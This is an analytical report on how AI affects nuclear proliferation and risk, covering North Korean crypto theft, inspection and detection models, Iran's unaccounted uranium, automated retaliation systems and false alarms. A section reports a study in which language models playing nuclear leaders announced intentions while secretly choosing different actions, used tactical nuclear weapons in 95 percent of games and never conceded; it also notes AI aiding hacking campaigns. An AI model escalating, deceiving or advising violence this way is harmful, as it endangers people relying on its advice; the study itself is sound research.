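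AI can help hackers write convincing messages and find weak points in software, but there is no public estimate of how much more North Korean hackers have stolen because of it. They stole more than $600 million from the computer game Axie Infinity in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A single large theft can double the total for a year, so a rise after 2022 is weak evidence that AI caused the increase.

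The evidence that the proceeds pay for weapons is fairly good, though most of it comes from intelligence that governments have not published. In 2023 Anne Neuberger, a White House cybersecurity official, said that cyberattacks and cryptocurrency theft funded about half of North Korea's missile programme. The UN panel reported in 2024 that one government put the share at 40 percent for all of North Korea's weapons of mass destruction. The US government has also found that many of the remote workers belong to bodies under the Munitions Industry Department, which helps run the weapons programmes. Nobody can use this evidence to trace a particular stolen dollar to a particular missile, but stolen money spent on other things still frees money for weapons.

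Extra money may not get North Korea many more warheads. The campaign group ICAN estimated that the country spent between $600 million and $900 million a year on nuclear weapons in 2023 and 2024, less than its hackers probably stole in 2025. If that rough estimate is right, enrichment capacity may now limit the arsenal more than money does. Extra money would be more useful for missiles, submarines and foreign components, and it weakens sanctions as a way to persuade Kim Jong Un to negotiate.

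Other governments under sanctions may also follow North Korea's example. North Korea took decades to train its hackers, but Anthropic reports that individuals and small groups using AI now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. A poor government could use AI in this way to steal cryptocurrency and fund a weapons programme. It would still have to convert the cryptocurrency into money that suppliers accept, which North Korea does through a network of brokers, many of them in China.

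## Whether inspectors could still find a hidden programme

A weapons programme takes years, even if AI speeds up some of the work, and foreign governments that discover it early can respond with sanctions, negotiation, sabotage or air strikes. A government that wants nuclear weapons therefore has to hide its programme. AI could help it do so, but could also help the people trying to find the programme.

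### How earlier programmes came to light

The IAEA designed its original safeguards to monitor sites that governments declare. Seals, cameras and regular measurements give inspectors a good chance of noticing if material leaves a declared plant, but much less chance of noticing an undeclared one. Iraq ran a large secret enrichment effort during the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors, and they learned of it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

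That failure led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a government gives the IAEA more information and lets inspectors visit more places. Inspectors also began to rely on environmental sampling, in which they wipe surfaces with a cloth and a laboratory checks it for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples, but the samples still contained enriched uranium.

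| Programme | What first gave it away | What confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment, 1991 | Defeat in war and a defector | Inspectors on the ground |
| North Korea's plutonium, 1992 | Inspectors' samples that contradicted its declaration | Nothing at the time, because it refused further access |
| Iran's Natanz and Arak sites, 2002 | An exiled opposition group | Satellite images and inspectors' visits |
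| Libya's centrifuges, 2003 | Intelligence on Khan's network and an intercepted shipment | Inspectors, after Qaddafi gave up the programme |
| Syria's reactor, 2007 | Israeli intelligence, including photographs from inside | Inspectors' samples after Israel bombed it |
| Iran's Fordow site, 2009 | American, British and French intelligence | Iran's own declaration and inspectors' visits |

As far as the public record shows, satellite images alone did not reveal any of these programmes. They were most useful once somebody knew where to look. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, the exiled group, revealed the Arak site in August 2002, and an American research institute confirmed it from satellite images that December, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Iran's Main Nuclear Facilities*. Syria's builders had disguised their reactor so well that the photographs from inside it mattered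 more than overhead images.

The methods work best together. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of Iran's past weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, then said that Iran had kept nuclear material in another warehouse nearby, at Turquzabad. Commercial satellite images showed that containers had left the site. Inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found uranium particles, and the IAEA did not consider Iran's explanations credible.

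The table is biased because it can only include programmes that somebody found. Several ran for years before anyone found them. Iran, for example, had been working on centrifuges since the 1980s when the exiles held their press conference.

### What AI adds to each method

At declared sites, AI can save inspectors time by searching months of camera footage for the few minutes in which something moved. Allison and Herzog report that the IAEA is also using digital twins, which are computer models of how a facility should behave, so that inspectors can investigate when the real facility behaves differently. These tools depend on cameras, measurements and records from inside the site, so they are of little use where inspectors cannot go.

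AI has had some of its clearest measured success with satellite images. In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri trained a program to look for surface-to-air missile sites across about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. Human analysts needed about 60 hours to search the area. With the program's help, the search took 42 minutes and was about as accurate (roughly 90 percent).

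Missile sites are an easier test for AI, however, because armies lay them out in standard patterns and there are many known examples to train on. Only a handful of secret enrichment plants have existed, and their builders tried to disguise them. Allison and Herzog see early promise in combining AI with satellites that measure heat, but say that deliberate concealment still makes it hard for AI to recognise nuclear sites without human help.

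Tunnels are a more basic problem. In January 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American group that specialises in satellite images, examined a military site where Iran was covering a new building with concrete and earth. The group expected only one or two entrances to remain visible once Iran had buried it. An AI model could spot a new entrance sooner than a person, but the image would not show what was behind it.

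Machine learning also helps the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban treaty tell explosions from earthquakes. In 2013 Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth reported that their program missed about 60 percent fewer seismic events than the automatic system the organisation was then using. But countries test a nuclear weapon late in a programme, if at all, and South Africa built its six bombs without a full test.

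Intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to search trade, shipping and financial records for suspicious purchases. A program can link a front company in one country to a freight agent in another faster than an analyst can. But innocent orders for pumps, valves and special metals vastly outnumber suspicious ones, so false alarms are the same problem here as for Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

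AI may weaken detection by informants more than any other method. It can help an agency translate and search stolen documents, but if it lets a small team do the work of a large one, as Allison and Herzog expect, fewer people will know the secret. If each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 300 people talks within a year is 95 percent. With 20 people it is 18 percent, rising to 63 percent over five years. Building and running an enrichment plant takes far more than 20 people, so this effect should be strongest for design and weaponization, which were already the easiest stages to hide.

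### The Relative Advantage Index

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of this contest. It scores concealment as *P(t)* and detection as *D(t)*, where *t* is the number of years since 2025. The gap between them, *P(t)* − *D(t)*, is the Relative Advantage Index. Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, so the index starts at −30. The scores have no natural unit, and their starting values reflect a judgement that detection is well ahead today.

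Concealment grows along an S-shaped curve:

***P(t)* = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*))**

It rises faster and faster at first, then levels off below 120 to reflect the physical limits on producing material. The growth rate *g* depends on how fast AI progresses. Allison and Herzog use 0.23 for slow progress (capabilities double about every three years), 0.33 for a middle case (about every two years) and 1.19 for very fast progress (about every seven months).

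Detection improves in steps, from 50 to 55 after three years and to 59 after seven. The reasoning is that governments and the IAEA have tended to adopt better methods after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's programme, while companies improve AI all the time.

The chance of detecting a secret attempt depends on the gap:

**chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))**

In the model, the chance of detection never falls below 10 percent, because a secret can always get out. Allison and Herzog assume that governments start 0.05 secret programmes a year, or one every twenty years. They get this figure by giving each of the ten or so advanced states that could build a bomb a 0.5 percent chance of trying in any year. As a check, they count two secret programmes that began and came to light between 1991 and 2024, which gives about 0.06 a year.

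With slow AI, the calculation runs as follows.

| Year | Concealment | Detection | Gap | Chance of detecting an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | −30 | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 34 | 55 | −21 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 46 | 55 | −9 | 97% |
| 6.3 | 55 | 55 | 0 | 55% |
| 7 | 60 | 59 | +1 | 46% |
| 8 | 67 | 59 | +8 | 14% |
| 10 | 80 | 59 | +21 | 10% |

Concealment overtakes detection after about 6.3 years. Multiplying the attempt rate by the chance of escaping detection and summing over ten years gives an expected 0.17 undetected attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−0.17), or about 16 percent.

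Allison and Herzog then add two complications. Governments may be more willing to try if they think they can avoid detection, so in some runs the attempt rate rises with the gap, towards a maximum of four times its starting value:

**attempts a year = 0.05 × [1 + 3 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (gap − 40)))]**

In other runs, governments invest heavily in detection. The detection score rises by 12 points after one year, by another 10 after three years and by another 10 after six. The detection curve also becomes steeper.

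| Case | Expected undetected attempts in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Slow AI | 0.17 | 16% |
| Middle AI | 0.26 | 23% |
| Fast AI | 0.40 | 33% |
| Fast AI, with opportunity inviting more attempts | 1.44 | 76% |
| The same, with large investment in detection | 0.90 | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the danger if AI progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very fast, they think governments would gain more from controlling the technology or from giving other states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

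### Testing the model

Allison and Herzog describe the index as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast. This caution is necessary because most of the results depend on a few assumptions.

The chance of detection falls sharply around the crossover, from about 98 percent when the gap is −10 to 12 percent when it is +10. Almost every attempt before the crossover is therefore detected, while almost nine in ten after it stay secret. If the attempt rate is fixed at 0.05 a year, the expected number of undetected attempts is roughly the years left after the crossover multiplied by 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045. This gives 0.17 for slow AI (3.7 years left), 0.25 for the middle case (5.6 years) and 0.40 for fast AI (8.9 years). The published results are almost identical, so in these runs the model essentially converts a crossover date into a number of undetected attempts.

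Nobody knows that date, because nobody can measure either score. If concealment started at 30 instead of 20, it would overtake detection after about four years with slow AI, and the expected number of undetected attempts would rise to about 0.27. This modest change in the assumed starting score matters about as much as the difference between slow and middle AI.

The shortcut also shows that the most alarming figure, 1.44, comes mostly from extra attempts. They account for 1.04 of the rise from 0.17, and faster AI accounts for 0.23. With a fixed attempt rate, the total over ten years cannot exceed 0.05 × 10 × 0.9 = 0.45, however good concealment becomes. The fourfold maximum is a guess about politics, though it may be a reasonable one. Allison and Herzog base it on the idea that two or three more governments might be tempted, and say they chose such values for "plausibility rather than precedent".

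With fast AI and a fixed attempt rate, investment in detection lowers the total only from 0.40 to 0.39. When the attempt rate can change, the total falls more, from 1.44 to 0.90, but mainly because a narrower gap tempts fewer governments, and hardly at all because inspectors catch more of those that try. With slow AI, the same investment seems to remove almost all the risk, cutting the total from 0.17 to 0.003. But concealment is still rising when the ten years end, and it would overtake detection about four months later. The investment usefully delays the crossover by four years, but Allison and Herzog wrongly treat it as infinitely far away in their walk-through of this case.

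The article contains other errors. It claims that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent halves the risk when AI progress is very fast. By its own formula, the share of attempts that can escape detection falls from 90 to 85 percent, which lowers the risk by about 6 percent. Equation 2, one printed version of the detection formula, has a reversed sign, so better concealment would make detection more likely. Equation 5 has the correct sign, and the published results fit that version. For fast AI with extra attempts, the printed equations give about 1.34 undetected attempts instead of 1.44, which does not change the ranking.

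The starting point is a more serious weakness. Allison and Herzog say they tuned the detection curve to match the IAEA's goal of about 90 percent, but at a gap of −30 the chance of detection is 99.999 percent. Past inspectors did far worse than that. The estimate of how often governments try has a related problem, because it uses only the attempts that came to light. It is also based on only two cases in 34 years, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.2 a year.

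Some of the model's simplifications make concealment look easier than it is. Each attempt faces a single chance of detection, whereas a real programme could be detected in any year it runs. If the chance were only 10 percent a year, outsiders would still have a 65 percent chance of finding a ten-year programme before it finished. In the model, AI also improves concealment continuously but improves detection only in a few jumps on fixed dates. Institutions do adopt tools slowly, but commercial satellite companies and private analysts can use the same AI models as everyone else without waiting for a crisis.

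The model is still useful for showing that a small, steady change in technology could lead to a sudden loss of confidence, and that the number of governments that try to hide a programme may matter more than how well each one hides it. Its percentages are not estimates of what will happen.

### Iran before the bombing

By March 2025, when American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, the country had much of what it would need for one. Its leaders have long said that their nuclear programme is peaceful. Vipin Narang, whose work Allison and Herzog draw on, calls this approach hedging. A government builds up its abilities under cover of a civilian programme and puts off deciding whether to make a bomb. He contrasts hedging with hiding a weapons programme and with sprinting openly for the bomb.

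Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers, Iran kept enrichment below 4 percent, gave up most of its enriched uranium and accepted unusually close inspection. President Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018. Iran gradually abandoned the limits, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. It began enriching uranium to 60 percent that April. Inspectors could still measure the uranium at declared plants, but they could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was making, which made it harder to rule out a hidden stock of machines.

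On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. That day Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning.

### Two attacks and a missing inventory

The first war lasted twelve days. American aircraft joined in on 22 June and struck nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The attacks destroyed or disabled nearly all of the roughly 22,000 centrifuges at the three sites, according to an assessment cited in L'Orient Today's *Work allegedly underway at mysterious underground site in Iran*.

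They did much less to settle what had happened to the uranium. The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent as of 13 June 2025. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that this could be enough for up to ten bombs after further processing. Most of the work of enriching natural uranium to weapons grade comes before 60 percent, so a fairly small plant could complete the enrichment. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount of the material was in tunnels at Isfahan.

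Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. The second war began on 28 February 2026, while Iran and the United States were still negotiating over the nuclear programme. Iranian security forces had violently put down mass protests weeks earlier. American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire began on 8 April, but fighting resumed on 8 July.

During the ceasefire Iran made the uranium harder to reach. *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) relays a CNN report that Iran had collapsed tunnels and mined the entrances. American intelligence sources thought this would complicate any plan to remove or destroy the material, and could help Iran claim that it had no access either. The blocked tunnels may also make theft harder if the government loses control of the area, but they prevent inspectors from counting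 the uranium inside.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto action there. Iran's ambassador to the agency said safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran has periodically let inspectors into sites the bombing did not affect, such as the Bushehr power reactor, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

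By November the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant that its inspectors had been due to visit the previous year. It told member states it did not know exactly where the plant was, whether it was operating as a nuclear facility under safeguards terms, or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in the tunnel network at Isfahan. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity in Iran* also points to a tunnel just north of the city as the likely site, though this is an inference from the tunnel's position.

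No agreement on removing the uranium is in sight. Trump said there was no need for a nuclear deal, and Iranian officials rejected proposals to send the material abroad, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026).

### Who now decides in Tehran

Iran's new supreme leader is Ali Khamenei's son Mojtaba. Azizi, an Iran specialist at the International Crisis Group, writes in *Tehran Games* (2026) that Mojtaba was injured in the strike that killed his father and has not appeared in public since. He communicates in writing or through deputies. In August he put Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, in charge of the council that handles national security.

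Azizi sees this as a sign that the new leader is consolidating power with hardliners close to him. On 30 November Rezaei said the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington accepted seven conditions, including an end to its naval blockade. He also threatened data centres in the Gulf and American bases in Europe if the war resumed.

Iran also shows signs of division. *Iran's hardliners warn of a 'coup' as US truce comes under pressure* (Salem, 2026) describes how some mourners at Ali Khamenei's funeral in July shouted "death to the compromiser" at Pezeshkian. Iran at least partly fits the definition of an unstable regime, since it has had mass protests, an emergency succession and open quarrels over the war. But the government has survived the killing of its leader, and there is no public evidence that rival forces have fought over nuclear material.

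The secrecy around Iran's leader makes the country's intentions hard to judge, and better satellites cannot solve that. The older Khamenei issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, though its practical force was unclear. His son can decide differently, and a decision to build a bomb might leave no visible trace until work began.

### Technology or access

In June 2025 the IAEA could estimate Iran's stock of its most sensitive uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. Seventeen months later it could not say where all of it was. This was because the war had begun and inspectors had lost their access, not because Iran had invented a better way of hiding uranium. Iran had declared even the missing plant at Isfahan, so it was not a secret that AI might have uncovered.

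Observers outside Iran have still been able to see some activity by satellite. Images from 18 June 2025, four days before the American strikes, show a truck leaving a tunnel complex near Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* asks whether Iran had moved uranium or equipment there before the strikes, but the images don't show whether it had. In June 2026, analysts were still watching vehicles at another part of this mountain, known as Pickaxe Mountain. Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* reports that inspectors have never visited Pickaxe Mountain.

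Finding such places seems to be getting easier. In November 2026 the same institute identified another underground site, Behjatabad, 62 kilometres from both Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain, and used satellite archives to date the start of construction, according to *İran'ın İsfahan ve Natanz nükleer sahaları arasında hızla yer altı tesisi inşa*, a report by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı. The institute thought the speed of the work was unusual, but Iran has many scattered underground facilities, and a government military store can look much like an enrichment plant from above. AI could help find more sites, but unless inspectors can visit them, analysts may not be able to tell what they are for.

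A sensor that could detect enriched uranium through a mountain would make Iran's refusal less important, but none is available. Spies may know more than inspectors do. Israel and the United States located Iran's leader and its nuclear scientists precisely enough to kill them, so they might notice an attempt to move or enrich the uranium. Their intelligence is less useful for persuading others, because they keep their sources secret and are at war with Iran. Inspectors can also show that a suspicion is wrong, as they did in early 2003 when they found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

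In Allison and Herzog's model, the detection score can only rise, but Iran shows that inspectors can also lose access. Suppose an attack or a political break with the IAEA cut the score by 20 points at the start. Even with slow AI, concealment would permanently overtake detection after about three years instead of six. The comparison is loose, because the score is meant to describe the whole world, and losing access to Iran doesn't stop inspectors from detecting programmes elsewhere. But it suggests that keeping inspectors in a country can help detection more than several technical upgrades.

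Even if inspectors could fully return to Iran's bombed sites, they might not be able to tell whether any material had been hidden. They would have to clear mines, dig out tunnels and measure material that the bombing may have scattered or buried. AI could help them compare old records with new measurements. But if they recovered 400 of the 440.9 kilograms, they would still have to decide whether the rest was under the rubble or in another tunnel. By the usual estimates, the missing amount would be nearly enough for one bomb.

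## AI in the arsenals that authoritarian governments already hold

Iran would still have to make a weapon from any uranium under Isfahan. Russia, China and North Korea built nuclear weapons long ago, so AI can no longer affect whether they get them, but it can still change how likely they are to use them. In the invented figures for the risk chain, raising the chance of misuse in existing arsenals by one percentage point added more deaths than tripling the success rate of weak programmes. People who think AI matters most in existing arsenals worry that it could automate retaliation, mislead leaders about an attack, expose hidden weapons, or help an outsider provoke a war.

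### Retaliation after the ruler's death

A dictator who keeps the launch decision to himself gives his enemies a reason to kill him first, since his death might leave nobody able to retaliate. He could authorise his officers to fire if he dies, but a ruler who fears a coup may not trust them. An automated system seems to solve this problem, because it cannot join a plot and gives nobody else the power to fire while he is alive and in contact.

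The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, during the Cold War. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once activated, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the sensors detected one, the system checked its communications link to the leadership, and if the link was dead, it passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. That official decided whether to launch, but might have known little beyond what the system showed. Some form of Perimeter may still be in service.

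A mistaken launch would have required a false sign of an explosion, a broken communications link and an official who fired anyway. If the first two were independent and each had a 1 percent chance of happening in a crisis, both would happen in one crisis in 10,000. In a real war they might well happen together, because heavy conventional bombing could cut communications and disturb the sensors.

Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret, so it can't have done much to deter an American attack. Its defenders argue that a leader who is sure retaliation will follow his death can wait to find out whether a warning is real, when he might otherwise feel he had to fire at once. The same could be true of a dictator with a small arsenal, if his sensors and communications were reliable.

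Under a North Korean law of September 2022, if an enemy attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, interprets this as a warning that killing Kim Jong Un would not neutralise the country's weapons. South Korea and the United States have simulated such "decapitation strikes" in joint exercises. Kim's fear of such a strike looks more reasonable since American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader.

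The North Korean condition is looser than the Soviet one. Perimeter needed evidence of a nuclear explosion, but conventional bombs or perhaps a cyberattack could put a command system in danger. The law also allows Kim to use nuclear weapons if an attack on the nuclear command is imminent, according to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*.

There is no public evidence that North Korea has a machine that can launch its missiles. "Automatically" in the law may only mean that officers must carry out standing orders. Analysts cited in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* warned that giving lower commanders this authority in a crisis could make a catastrophic miscalculation more likely. While Kim is in control, only he can decide to launch. The law creates a body to assist him, but its role will probably be nominal,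 according to APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*.

North Korea's parliament revised the constitution in March 2026, and the government published the full text in November, according to *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026). Cole (2026) reports in *North Korea drops new constitution* that the revision strengthens Kim's authority over the nuclear forces. Neither the constitution nor the 2022 nuclear law would necessarily bind him in a war. Davenport thinks the 2022 law is unlikely to stop the government from changing its nuclear policy, because the parliament that passed it is largely symbolic.

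Automatic retaliation would be especially risky in an unstable country. When the KGB cut Gorbachev's communications in August 1991, a system that relied on loss of contact alone could have registered the coup as a foreign attack. Perimeter would also have needed signs of a nuclear explosion. Designers can add conditions to prevent mistakes, but each one gives an enemy another way to block retaliation, so automation doesn't remove the always/never problem.

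### Whether automation makes a threat more believable

A ruler might also want an automated system to help him win a confrontation. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed enemy is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. Fear of death would not stop a computer, so the threat may be more convincing if the ruler hands it the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car.

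Three surveys in Britain tested the idea. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version humans keep control of the launch, while in the other an AI system launches automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

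| Participants | Believed chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO intervened | Support for defying the threat | Believed chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher with automation | Lower with automation | 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher with automation | No clear difference | Higher with automation |
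| 117 members of parliament, 2024 | No difference (about 39% in both versions) | 9 points lower with automation | No clear difference |

In the first survey, 20 percent of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 percent for the ordinary one. The automated version included a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the second survey because it might have exaggerated the effect. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

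The politicians' answers are harder to explain, because they were more willing to give in to the automated threat but did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates, or thought it would be easier to justify backing down to voters. The small sample also meant that each politician saw both versions, which may have prompted some to answer them differently. The difference of nine percentage points amounts to only about ten of the 117 politicians.

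The surveys measure how people respond to a threat, so they are only indirect evidence about the ruler who makes it. They suggest that automation could give him a modest advantage, which might tempt him to adopt it. But the participants knew the system existed, whereas a real ruler would have to convince his enemies that it did. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that no government is likely to reveal the software and a ruler could bluff. They think a claim to have such a system would be more believable from an autocrat known to distrust his army, or from a leader who was losing a war.

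### Would a dictator give up the decision?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader would let a machine make the most important decision of his life, and that dictators would be the least willing. In China, only Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 published Chinese military requests for AI projects found none for nuclear decisions. There are also technical reasons for caution, since no nuclear war has produced data to train such a system, and an enemy might fool it by manipulating the information it receives.

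The study of Chinese requests is weak evidence, since an army is unlikely to advertise its secret nuclear projects. The argument that dictators guard the decision to launch is stronger, but it applies mainly while the ruler is alive. A dictator might want a machine to retaliate after his death even if he would never let one overrule him. Perimeter, for example, left the decision with Soviet leaders while they were alive.

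Crisis games suggest that some people would be tempted to automate nuclear retaliation. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes a game run by Jacquelyn Schneider, an American political scientist, in which players worry that they will lose control of their nuclear forces. Many of those who feared a total breakdown wanted algorithms to decide when to retaliate. The game is short and stressful, and players did not usually have to explain how such a system would work, so their choices are a poor guide to what a government would build.

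The American armed forces don't seem to be in a hurry to adopt AI for nuclear uses. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence and office work, and that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat". But the United States has submarines that would survive almost any attack, so its lack of urgency is little guide to North Korea, which can't be sure its weapons would survive.

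### False alarms and shorter decisions

A ruler who never lets a machine launch nuclear weapons could still launch them himself because a machine misled him. In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a fault because the number was oddly low and the warning radars had detected none. He reported a malfunction instead of an attack, according to War on the Rocks, an American defence website. An AI system might not make the same judgement, because Petrov relied on his general knowledge of what a real attack would probably look like.

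AI could reduce the number of false alarms by comparing satellite, radar and other data faster than people can. Whether this makes war less likely depends on how people react to the alarms that remain. The danger is that they will trust the machine over their own judgement, a tendency called automation bias.

Greater trust in a warning system could cancel out the benefit of fewer false alarms. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a system gives one false alarm every ten years and there is a 1 percent chance that leaders act on it. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is 0.1 percent. If AI cut false alarms to one every hundred years, but greater trust raised the chance of leaders acting on one to 20 percent, the yearly risk would double to 0.2 percent.

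Leaders may also have less time to decide. AI Frontiers estimates that they have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and warns that manoeuvrable hypersonic weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance, could reduce this to less than ten. Countries that rely on ground radar rather than satellites, which can detect the launch itself, would lose the most time. India and Pakistan already have only minutes, so any reduction there would be smaller.

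Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, adds that software may generate a menu of responses for commanders under pressure, and that this menu could leave out more creative ways of ending a crisis. Under personal rule, officials could choose a model that produces the answers the leader wants, and he might mistake those answers for an independent opinion.

AI could also protect arsenals. It can help find flaws in command-system software before hackers do, and Scharre and Depp report some American work on this. At storage sites, it could search camera footage for unusual movements. These tools would help a government that fears theft, although one group of officers could also use them to watch another.

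### Language models in a simulated crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) examined how three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, handle nuclear confrontations. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

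In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other side's next move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate the confusion of a real crisis, the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the affected side knew this was an accident.

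At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, in a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose less extreme actions, and the accident rule raised them to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Share of games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
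|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The biggest change came when a game had a deadline. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost every game against the other models, but when there was one it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won most of its games. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

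The rules probably explain part of the aggression. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. All-out war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn. A model that made concessions would therefore tend to lose, and it had no real population to protect. The study had no human players for comparison, but Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

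After 268 nuclear threats and attacks, the opponent reduced its level of violence only 25 percent of the time. This is poor evidence against Waltz, because his argument depends on rulers who want to survive and keep their countries. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Payne also suggests that human restraint may be more fragile than it looks, since few severe nuclear crises have tested it.

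Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and AI Frontiers doubts that a leader would follow a model's advice against his own judgement. The games are therefore weak evidence of whether Kim or Putin would fire, and more useful as a warning about the advice models might give. A model that seems restrained in ordinary tests may recommend escalation when its users describe a crisis as their last chance, and a ruler who expects an attack within hours would probably describe it that way.

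The choice of model could matter too. In one scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All three models are now out of date, and 21 games are too few to give precise rates. Finding out how a current model would advise a government would require testing that model, ideally alongside human advisers and under rules that do not reward escalation.

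### Finding a small arsenal

North Korea's nuclear forces depend heavily on missiles that it can move and hide. AI can search satellite images, radar data and intercepted signals for the missiles' launchers much faster than people can. If Kim Jong Un feared that his enemies could track most of the launchers, he might scatter them early in a crisis, let officers fire without further orders, or use the missiles before he lost them.

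Disarming him would require extremely good tracking. If the attacker has the same chance *p* of destroying each of *n* launchers, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *p*ⁿ. The next table shows this chance.

| Number of launchers | Attacker destroys each with 80% probability | With 90% probability | With 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 10% |
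| 20 | 99% | 88% | 18% |
| 60 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 45% |

An attacker with a 90 percent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers should still expect two to survive on average. Missile defences might stop the missiles from those two, but few governments would risk losing a city if the defences failed. Treating each launcher's survival as independent may be too favourable to the defender, however, because an AI that learned to recognise the vehicles that carry the missiles might expose most of them at once. A ruler also cannot tell how well his enemies are tracking his launchers, so he may fear a disarming strike that they could not carry out.

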